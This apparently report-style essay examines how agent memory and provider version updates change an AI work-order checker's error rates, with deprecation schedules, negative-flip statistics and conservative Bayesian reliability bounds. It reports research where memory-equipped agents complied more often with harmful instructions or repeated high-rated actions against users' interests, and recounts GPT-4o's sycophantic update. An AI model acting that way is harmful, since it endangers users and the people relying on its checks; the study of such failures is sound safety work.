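Even accurate records of harmless work can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up a memory from ordinary web tasks and then gave them harmful instructions. The share they carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The share rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests, so the overall pattern is probably not chance, though a rise of six percentage points on one model could be.

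The researchers then replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. On the web tests, Claude's rate returned to 17% and GPT-4o's to 38%, so the length of the text had not caused the change. They attribute the change to the records of completed tasks, which show an agent how to proceed but contain no examples of when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

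A checking agent could develop a similar bias, because its job is to stop the few bad orders among many good ones. Suppose it wrongly returns 2% of the 490 complete orders each day and misses 1% of omissions. Planners would object to about ten returns a day, but probably no one would notice the one defective order it let through every ten days. If it learned from complaints, nearly all its notes would record isolations that turned out to be unnecessary. It would then return fewer complete orders but might miss more omissions, and the site would see only the drop in returns.

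The change can be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave agents memories in which certain actions had earned high ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 repeated those actions even when they went against the interests of the user or others. In a longer customer-service simulation, the agent's behaviour stayed safe for many rounds, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. The miss rate at the site could therefore jump without an update, a new prompt or a fault at the provider.

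### Compared with an operator's learning curve

The students on the Rancor reactor simulator cut their errors per task by 72% between their first and fourth sessions. With corrections, Sonnet 5's failures fell from 71 to 49 (31%) over four rounds of banking tasks, and Mistral Large's fell from 88 to 74 (16%). The tasks are too different to compare directly how fast the students and the agents improved, and the students also repeated some scenarios. Still, the agents' progress resembles practice in one respect, because most of it came from meeting the same situation again.

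People and agents differ more in how they retain what they have learned. A person who stops practising gradually forgets, while an agent's stored note stays the same until something edits it. But notes can become harder to use as more accumulate. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and asked the agents about facts from earlier sessions. Accuracy tended to fall as the histories grew. Some systems lost details each time they rewrote a summary. Others still held the fact, but similar entries crowded it out, or the agent gave a value that a later session had replaced.

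At the site, the second kind of loss might mean that the agent finds the isolation points for pump 4A when the order is for pump 4B. An operator can make the same mistake, but rest or a refresher course would not help the agent. Engineers would have to improve its search or reorganise its notes.

A new copy of the agent can read the whole store of notes on its first day, while a new human checker starts as a beginner. But a bad note also reaches every connected copy at the same time, so a second agent that reads the same notes offers little protection against the first one's errors.

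### When months of service could earn credit

Even an agent with a memory store should not automatically get the credit that SPAR-H gives for months of service. Saved experience has raised success, lowered it or made no clear difference, depending on the model, the feedback and the memory method.

Lorica suggests a better comparison, with an identical agent whose memory the operator wipes between tasks. If both agents read the same orders, neither a change in the work nor a fault at the provider can be mistaken for learning. The orders should include some equipment that appears in the notes and some that does not, to show whether the benefit extends beyond repeated cases.

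Such a test takes a lot of data. Suppose the copy without notes misses 2% of omissions and the copy with notes misses 1%. If each copy read a separate set of orders, the site would need about 2,300 defective orders per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten a day, collecting enough for one copy would take nearly eight months. Giving both copies the same orders can reduce the number needed. The site can also use old orders with known omissions, as long as the agent has never made notes on them.

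If the copy with notes halves the miss rate, the site can reasonably use the lower figure, but only for the store of notes it tested. An agent that writes new notes every day keeps changing what it reads. The site could have the agent write to a draft store, then check the notes and release them once a month. The agent would learn more slowly, and its error rate would change in steps on known dates, as it does with version updates.

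### The same notes under new weights

A memory store is plain text, so it can survive a version update unchanged, but its effect may change. Tablan and colleagues tested this by freezing the stores that their two models had built with corrections and giving each model the other's. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6% without memory to 29% with Sonnet 5's notes, better than with its own. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 25% to 31% with Mistral's notes, well below the 49% it had reached with its own in the last round.

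The most telling tasks are those the reader never solved alone but the writer had solved at least once. With the writer's notes, the reader succeeded in about 31% of attempts, whichever model wrote the notes. A lesson that had worked for one model was therefore usually not enough for the other to succeed. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work, *MemCollab*, in which one model's notes could lower another's score below what it achieved without memory, because the notes contained the first model's habits as well as facts about the task.

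A model's weights also affect how well it uses notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training a model to use a fixed set of notes raised its accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. The best memory method can also differ between models. Of the five methods in *AgentStream*, A-Mem gave GPT-5.4 its best average score and Gemini 3.1 Pro its worst.

Some memory stores depend even more directly on the model because it keeps rewriting them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained such a store, the system lost facts it had kept. Stores that kept separate, searchable entries were almost unaffected. A site that expects frequent model updates has reason to prefer separate entries, or at least to keep the original logs so that a new model can rebuild the notes.

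Suppose version A often misreads old scanned drawings. After several corrections, it saves the rule "use the equipment list instead of the scan" in its notes. Version B reads the scans well, but it follows the saved rule and misses isolations that appear only on the drawings. Neither a test of B without the notes nor A's record with them would reveal the problem.

The site should therefore record each error rate with both the model version and a dated copy of the store. It also needs that copy to undo an update. If B adds notes for a month before the site goes back to A, A will run with a store that nobody has tested it on.

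## What a version update does to individual errors

After a version update, the agent may miss fewer isolations overall but still miss some that the old version caught. The provider largely decides when the update happens and how much warning the site gets.

### How providers release and retire versions

Providers usually release a new version under a new name and keep the old one running for a time. A customer can pin a version by giving its exact name in every request, or let the provider choose through an alias, such as a name ending in "latest". Pinning delays an update but rarely prevents it, because providers retire old versions to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives this as the reason for retiring models.

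The table shows the minimum notice of a version's retirement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promised in their 2026 documentation, and what happens to requests for that version after it is retired.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Later requests for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised models; possibly two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fail |
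| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | Go to a replacement or fail, depending on the customer's settings |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews and "latest" names | Often go to a newer version |

OpenAI gave customers six months to leave GPT-5, but its November 2026 schedule allows only three months, from 14 October to 14 January, for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic announced the end of Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and switched it off on 30 November, about 14 months after its release. The invented site receives about 600 defective orders in 60 days, about a quarter of the 2,300 per version that it would need to tell a 1% miss rate from a 2% one.

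Microsoft, which sells access to models from several developers, sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months later. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days beforehand. Customers on its standard service can choose to upgrade when Microsoft adopts a new default version, only at retirement, or never. If they choose never to upgrade, the agent stops working when the model retires. When two 2024 versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. It upgrades one region at a time, so two sites of the same company could temporarily run different versions.

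Even when a user pins a model by name, a different model may answer. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, after 29 days' notice, it has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On the company's cloud platform, a request for a retired version typically returns an error instead, according to Google Cloud.

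Some customers don't choose which model version they use. Microsoft's model router picks a model for each request from a pool, and InfoQ (2026) reports that customers on the default settings receive changes to the pool automatically. One change added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models and removed four older models.

As with faults in the serving stack, an error message can be safer than a silent change. A redirect keeps the agent running, but on a version the site may never have tested.

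### Counting lost successes

Suppose the site runs versions A and B on the same 1,000 defective orders. A misses 20 omissions and B misses 10. Comparing them order by order might give this result:

| | B catches the omission | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches the omission** | 972 | 8 | 980 |
| **A misses it** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The eight omissions that A catches and B misses are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The 18 that only B catches are positive flips. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference:

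change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of cases

The gain here is (18 − 8) / 1,000, or one percentage point. The site can't tell from the two miss rates alone how many cases A got right and B gets wrong. With 20 misses for A and 10 for B, there could be anywhere from zero to ten of these negative flips.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. For B, this is 8/980, or 0.8%. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give almost the same figure, but the two calculations differ widely when the old version was often wrong.

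Lost successes can matter even when the total number of errors falls, because people adapt to the errors they know. Suppose all 20 of A's misses involve old scanned drawings. Technicians know this, so they overlook only 1 in 200 omissions on those jobs, compared with 1 in 50 elsewhere. A's misses then lead to an average of 0.1 jobs on live equipment (20/200). If B's two shared misses involve scans but its eight new ones do not, the average is 0.17 (2/200 + 8/50). B makes half as many errors, but the average number of jobs on live equipment is 70% higher until technicians learn where B fails.

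Some flips happen by chance. If a version has a 2% chance of missing each omission, independently on every reading, a second run of the same version on the 1,000 orders would miss about 20, nearly all of which it caught the first time. Sheng and Lu therefore set randomness to the minimum. They also cite Cacioli, who argues that repeated runs measure change more reliably than a single run of each version.

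### The same prompt under successive versions

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with the same prompts, on a task somewhat like checking work orders. Each model read a search query and a passage of text, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these grades with those of human assessors on two public collections, from 2019 and 2020.

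With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model works through a few steps and gives a grade directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each question in a fixed rubric, and a procedure turns the ratings into a grade. The table shows how often the models' grades matched the human ones exactly.

| Version | Direct prompt, 2019 | Direct prompt, 2020 | Rubric, 2019 | Rubric, 2020 |
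|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.80% | 60.26% | 38.95% | 50.40% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.63% | 38.71% | 45.06% | 51.44% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.13% | 37.16% | 44.52% | 47.96% |

Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered the score by about 20 percentage points under the direct prompt but raised it under the rubric. Whether customers saw an improvement therefore depended on which prompt they used.

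The fall under the direct prompt probably overstates the loss of ability, because exact matching counts a grade of 2 instead of 3 as wrong. On the 2019 collection, the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.609 to 0.557. GPT-5 Mini could still distinguish more relevant passages from less relevant ones nearly as well as the earlier model, but it used the scale differently. A new prompt might recover much of the loss, although Yu and colleagues did not test that.

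Other families showed no common pattern. Llama improved with every version. Qwen's exact matches under the rubric on the 2019 collection fell from 48% with version 2.5 to 15% with version 3, then rose to 56% with version 3.5. Under the direct prompt, Gemini Flash did best with version 3.6 on both collections and slightly worse with versions 3.7 and 3.8.

Yu and colleagues also counted negative flips, but they describe the rates in a way that doesn't fit their results. They report that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements under the direct prompt. But exact matches fell from about 58% of all judgements to about 37%, so GPT-5 Mini must have lost at least 36% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements, and more if it corrected any of GPT-4o Mini's errors. The 28.0% makes sense only as a share of all judgements.

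The Llama results support this reading. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 gives a rate of 6.7%, and going back from 3.1 to 3 gives 21.8%. If both are shares of all judgements, the difference between them must equal the difference in accuracy between the versions. Both differences are about 15 points. Dividing the published rates by the old version's accuracy gives the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu define it:

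| Update | Prompt | Lost, as a share of all judgements | Lost, as a share of old successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 28.0% | About 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Rubric | 11.5% | About 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Direct | 22.6% | About 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Direct | 6.7% | About 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct | 5.7% | About 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 2.3% | About 5% |

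The correction makes several updates look much worse. Llama 3.1 matched the human grades far more often than Llama 3, but it misjudged more than a quarter of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly. Under the rubric, GPT-5 Mini failed on a quarter of the cases where the older version had succeeded, even though its average rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released three weeks after 3.7, lost the smallest share of earlier successes. Customers who pin a version for a year or more may skip several small updates like this and then face one large change.

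Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini version three times on the 2019 collection, and each version's overall accuracy hardly varied between runs. This rules out chance as the cause of large changes in the average, but individual changes between right and wrong answers could still be due to chance, because random gains and losses can cancel out in the total.

### Flips on six benchmarks

Sheng and Lu used more varied tasks to test five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They treated the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case. All the models have 7 to 9 billion weights, which anyone can download. The table shows the ranges across the five main updates.

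| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy, points | Negative flips | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 217 to 365 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 38 to 61 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 31 to 132 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 115 to 248 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10 to 17 | 10% to 25% |
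| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 17 to 40 | 10% to 14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every one of them included negative flips. In the most extreme case, Mistral 0.3 scored 1.8 points higher than version 0.2 on MATH but failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved.

Some of the correct answers lost in the update were probably lucky guesses. The models scored close to the 25% chance level on GPQA, which offers four options per question. If both versions guessed at random, the new one would miss three quarters of the questions the old one got right, without being any worse overall.

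These models are small and well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so their flip rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do at the site. A very accurate version also cannot have a high negative flip rate, because it makes few errors of any kind. Qwen 3, for example, got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 GSM8K problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved. But it got only about 80 problems wrong in total, so more than a third of its errors were new. For a checker that misses 1% of omissions, the share of errors that are new is more informative than the negative flip rate.

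Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which cases would flip. On multiple-choice questions, the best predictor was low confidence by the new version, measured by the probability it gave its chosen answer. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text often helped. No single measure worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely improved on the best single measure.

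The predictions also depended on knowing which questions the old version had answered correctly, and a working site doesn't have that information. Among those questions in MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence separated flips from other cases with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. When Sheng and Lu included the questions that the old version had got wrong, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above guessing. Low confidence shows that a case is hard, but not whether the old version would do better.

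A site could still send the riskiest cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases in three comparisons, using the differences between versions as the warning sign:

| Update and benchmark | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 27% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 31% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29% | +1.8 |

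The old version corrected some errors but made others on cases that the new version would have got right. Even the clear success, a gain of 1.8 points on HumanEval, is a net gain of only three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning sign after seeing the results, whereas a site would have to choose it beforehand. The site would also need to keep both versions in service and have access to token probabilities, which many providers don't return.

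### Why old successes disappear

Some new versions are made by training an old one further. Training on new tasks adjusts weights that the old tasks also use, and the right answers most likely to be lost are those on which the model was nearly undecided. Suppose the old version gives a 55% probability to returning an order and 45% to passing it. A shift of six percentage points would change its answer, but the same shift would make no difference at 95% to 5%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the gap between the right answer and its closest rival the margin, and explains that small margins make flips more likely.

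Narrow margins account for only some of the flips that Sheng and Lu found. On MMLU-Pro, questions on which the old version had low confidence flipped much more often than others, but on HumanEval, the old version's confidence predicted flips little better than chance. Forgetting can't explain every case either. Gemma 2 has 9 billion weights and Gemma 1.1 has 7 billion, so the new version is a different network, not the old one with adjusted weights. Two such networks can make different errors even if neither has forgotten anything.

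An update can also change the format of an answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is most often quoted for reporting a steep fall in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the newer version had put formatting marks around its code, which made even correct programs fail the test. The paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy in recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. The test contained only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the older version nearly always answered "prime" while the newer one nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version could reliably tell primes from other numbers, so the update had mainly changed the default answer.

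A changed output format can still cause the site to miss an omission. Suppose the scaffold returns an order only if the agent's answer contains a field called "missing isolation". If the new version describes the problem correctly in a sentence but leaves out the field, the order passes. A summary of Microsoft's advice on replacing models (news.baeke.info, 2026) warns that a replacement can drop data fields or reorder its use of tools without a crash or a rise in recorded errors. Rewriting a few lines of code could fix the format problem, but an agent that can no longer read the drawings might need a different model.

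An update can also change how often a model refuses. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% in June. A new version might refuse to read an order that mentions explosives or toxic gas. This is harmless if the scaffold sends refusals to a person, but dangerous if the scaffold treats any answer without an objection as approval.

Prompts can fit the old version too closely. If version A tends to be lenient, engineers may tell it to be extremely strict. Version B may follow that instruction more literally and return many complete orders. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 11,787 flips between Gemini Flash versions. Under the direct prompt, the most common error was giving too much weight to one word or detail, in 31% of cases. Under the rubric, 33% of errors came from dismissing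 slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18%, the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash was classifying some of its own errors, but the researchers checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with its classifications.

An update can remove settings that a site relied on. Anthropic's newer models don't allow changes to temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so a site that had set it to the minimum must use the default. A new version may also take longer to answer. Google plans to send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026, and Releasebot quotes Google's warning that Carbon can spend more time reasoning on complex tasks. If the site's software stops waiting after 60 seconds, a more accurate version could fail on more orders because it doesn't finish them in time.

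### The GPT-4o rollback

An update can improve the measures its developer watches but make other behaviour worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the existing name. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version had also reinforced people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

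OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

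OpenAI did not publish a count of negative flips, the correct answers that the update turned into wrong ones. The case still shows how a change in manner could affect a model that checks work orders. A planner might write "isolations confirmed with operations" on an order that is missing an isolation. A more agreeable version of the model could accept the note, where the old version would have looked at the drawing. A test made only of orders without such notes would not detect the difference.

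OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old version and enough servers to run it. The invented site could do the same only until its provider retired version A. In the earlier table, returning from B to A would recover the eight omissions that only A catches but lose the 18 that only B catches.

### Training a version to keep old successes

Developers can make negative flips rarer by training for it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues, who set a limit on the negative flip rate and looked for the most accurate model within it. They then replaced the strict limit with a penalty that is easier to train on. In simplified form, the training minimises

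error on the task + λ × disagreement with the old version

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ makes the new version copy the old one, which prevents negative flips but also any improvement. The developer has to choose a value in between, and too much imitation preserves old errors along with old successes.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this for language models in *MUSCLE*. They add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to an updated model already trained for a particular task. They train the adapter to imitate both the old and new versions, relying more on the old one where the new one is wrong. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method requires access to the weights of both versions and separate training for each task, so it suits a site that runs its own models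 but not one that rents a model from a provider.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues) deals with image classifiers that learn new categories over time. Each added category narrows the margins of the old ones. The method adjusts the scores during training to protect the old margins, but too much protection makes the model worse at the new categories. To counter this, the developer also trains an independent new model, and the final model learns from both it and the old version. Each update therefore requires training two new models.

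Other methods avoid some of this training. *RAGFlip* (2026), which studies flips caused by replacing a search component, cites a method that blends the old and new models' weights. Blending requires two networks with the same structure, so it wouldn't work for an update such as Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. A developer can also combine the answers of several models, but then has to pay to run all of them on every request.

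None of these methods can target successes that the provider doesn't know about. A provider could protect its model's results on public benchmarks while the model loses the ability to find a missing isolation on one site's drawings. Unless the site shares its test orders with the provider, it has to rely on its cases being similar to the ones the provider protected.

### One person at a time or every copy at once

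An update changes every copy of an agent at once, so the range of possible outcomes is much wider than when a site replaces its human checkers one by one, even if the average error rate is the same.

Suppose any new checker, human or AI, has an 80% chance of being good and missing 0.5% of omissions, and a 20% chance of being poor and missing 5%. The expected miss rate is 1.4%, or about 51 misses a year. If the site replaces six human checkers who share the orders equally, and their abilities are independent, the chance that all six are poor is 1 in 15,625. There is about a 10% chance that three or more are poor, and with exactly three the overall miss rate would be 2.75%. If the site instead updates an AI agent that reads every order, there is a 20% chance that the overall miss rate will be 5%, or about 180 misses a year.

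Replacing checkers gradually also gives supervisors time to learn. If the first new checker does badly, they can improve the training before the next one starts, while experienced checkers still handle five sixths of the orders. After a full update, the new version handles every order, and the site has no older version in service to compare it with. Other sites that use the same model may be updated on the same day, so the company can't count on moving work to them.

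Uniform change also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy at once. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, faster than any employer could undo six people's bad habits.

A site that pins its version can avoid the sudden change by running both versions for a while. If A and B both read every order and the software returns any order that either one flags, the only omissions in the table that get through are the two that both versions miss. That is 0.2%, or about 7 misses a year, compared with 73 for A alone and 36 for B alone. Two copies of B would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same omissions. The site would have to pay for two readings and handle the orders that either version flagged by mistake, and the arrangement would end when the provider retired A.

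## How much old evidence says about a new version

After an update, the site has a long record for the old version and almost none for the new one. It can start a new record, which is slow, or carry over some of the old record, which is risky if the update made the model worse. The size of this problem depends on how much evidence it takes to assess one unchanging version.

### Clean demands for a single version

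As before, a version with error rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent demands without a failure. After n clean demands, the site can reject any p for which this chance is below 5%. Engineers call this 95% confidence that the error rate is lower. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3 / p

| Error rate to rule out | Clean demands needed | Time at 500 a day | Time at ten a day |
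|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 6 days | 10 months |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 60 days | 8 years |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 600 days | 82 years |

The shorter times apply if the site counts every wrong verdict as a failure, including complete orders that the agent returns by mistake, because all 500 daily orders are then demands. If the site counts only missed omissions, as in the example so far, it has ten demands a day.

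Few versions stay in service long enough for the strictest test, which is to rule out an error rate of 0.00001 and takes almost 20 months even if every order counts. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4.5 in service for about 14 months, and Microsoft normally plans for 18 months. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.001 takes ten months, which would leave the site about four months to use the result on a model like Sonnet 4.5.

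A version also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A version with an error rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands. After one failure, the site needs about 4,700 demands in total to reach the same confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an assessor starts with no information and a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore watch the program run that long without failing or start with very strong beliefs about its reliability.

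### What a clean record takes for granted

The formula assumes the test cases resemble real use. If 10% of the site's defective orders are for unusual jobs, 3,000 clean demands include only 300 for such jobs. The site can then rule out a miss rate above 0.1% overall, but only one above 1% for unusual jobs.

The demands must also be independent. Suppose the orders come in batches of ten near-copies, and the agent gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The 3,000 orders then amount to only 300 separate tests, which can rule out an overall error rate above 1%, ten times the original figure.

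The evidence also depends on someone noticing the failures. If auditors spot only half of the agent's misses, 3,000 demands without a detected miss rule out only miss rates above 0.2%. With both problems together, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 2%.

### Discarding, pooling or discounting

Suppose version A failed twice in 20,000 demands, and its replacement, version B, has had 1,000 demands without a failure. The simplest cautious choice is to discard A's record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, report that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this may be too strict, because evidence from a slightly different system is "still relevant, but a little less so". It is difficult to say how much less relevant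 A's record is to B.

One approach gives each old demand a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the error rate before seeing the data. The Beta(1,1) prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In a Beta(a,b) distribution the average is a / (a + b). Each failure adds 1 to a and each success adds 1 to b, so an old demand with weight w adds only w. B's expected error rate is therefore

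(1 + 2w) / (2 + 20,000w + 1,000)

| Treatment of A's record | Weight | Expected error rate of B | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| Discount | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| Pool | 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0003 |

The choice of weight changes the expected rate sevenfold and the upper limit tenfold. Even with a weight as low as 0.1, A's record counts as 2,000 demands, twice as many as B has faced.

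Pooling could hide a bad update. If B's true error rate were 0.002, about twenty times A's, B would still have a 14% chance of completing 1,000 demands without a failure. The site would then report an expected rate of 0.00014, which is too low by a factor of 14.

Justifying a weight for the old evidence would require a measure of how similar two versions are in the ways that affect their failures. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure existed for software. The rate at which the versions agree isn't enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 defective orders, A and B gave the same verdict on 974 but shared only two misses. A weight of 0.974 would be absurd, because nearly all the agreement came from easy orders that both versions caught.

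A weight also misrepresents the assessor's doubt, because it shortens the old record as if A had faced fewer demands with the same low failure rate. An assessor usually thinks that the update probably did no harm, but that there is a small chance it did a lot. The shorter record does not describe that chance of serious harm, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do.

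### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the assessor finds the one that gives the worst answer after the test results and reports that answer.

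*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to replacements such as a new protection system for a nuclear plant. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one.

Both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.89. In that case the new system's failure probability is at most 0.001. In the remaining 11% of cases, the assessor has claimed nothing about the new system, so the worst possibility is that it fails every time. Its expected failure probability is then

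0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

A single success rules out a system that always fails. After ten successes, the most damaging possibility for the 11% is a failure probability of about 0.096. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would do less harm in future. The chance of ten successes is 0.990 at a failure probability of 0.001 and 0.366 at 0.096. Weighting the two possibilities by these chances gives

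(0.89 × 0.990 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 0.366 × 0.096) / (0.89 × 0.990 + 0.11 × 0.366) = 0.0051

After 1,000 successes, the most damaging value is about 0.002, and the expected failure probability falls to 0.00104. The table shows how the result depends on the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 10 successes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
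|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ten successes make a very large difference because they rule out the catastrophic cases, but no number of successes can bring the result below 0.001. The assessor said that the old system's failure rate was at most 0.001 and that the new system's was no higher. Both statements would be true if both systems had a failure rate of exactly 0.001. The least favourable prior therefore gives any lower rate zero probability, and new data cannot raise a probability of zero.

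This can make the answer needlessly pessimistic. After 10,000 successes, a Beta(1,1) prior with no old data would give an expected failure probability of about 0.0001, a tenth of the conservative result. To lower the floor, the assessor has to make a stronger claim about the old system. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults at all, the worst-case figure after 10,000 successes falls to 0.000037. That belief might be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but it is indefensible for a language model known to make mistakes.

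The site can lower the floor by using A's long record. With a Beta(1,1) prior, two failures in 20,000 demands support 99% confidence that A's error rate was at most 0.00042. If the site is also 90% confident that B is no worse than A, B's worst-case expected rate after 1,000 clean demands is 0.00046. That is less than half the rate the site gets by discarding A's record, and more than three times the pooled rate. Giving A's record a weight of about 0.075 would produce the same result, but the worst-case calculation starts from two beliefs that people can question.

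A's record is most useful in the first weeks or months after an update. After about 2,300 demands without a failure, the Beta(1,1) calculation from B's data alone gives a lower expected failure rate than the conservative method.

### Where confidence in an update could come from

Littlewood and colleagues chose the 90% as an illustration and knew of no case where anyone had quantified this belief. One source for such a number is the history of earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini start from ignorance about a development method and calculate that, if it has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2).

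After ten harmless updates, the formula gives a 92% chance that the eleventh will also be harmless. Reaching 99% would take 98 harmless updates in a row, or 49 years at two a year. The invented site has had two updates, one that halved the miss rate and one that raised it by half. For that record, the general version of the formula, (successes + 1) / (n + 2), gives a 50% chance that the next update will be harmless.

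Public benchmark results look more encouraging, since Sheng and Lu found higher accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons. But developers work to raise public benchmark scores and don't tune their models for one site's isolation rules. An update's effect can also depend on the prompt, as it did for GPT-5 Mini. An assessor should therefore have less confidence in an update's performance on the site's own prompt than benchmark history alone would suggest.

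### Why the old distribution is an optimistic prior

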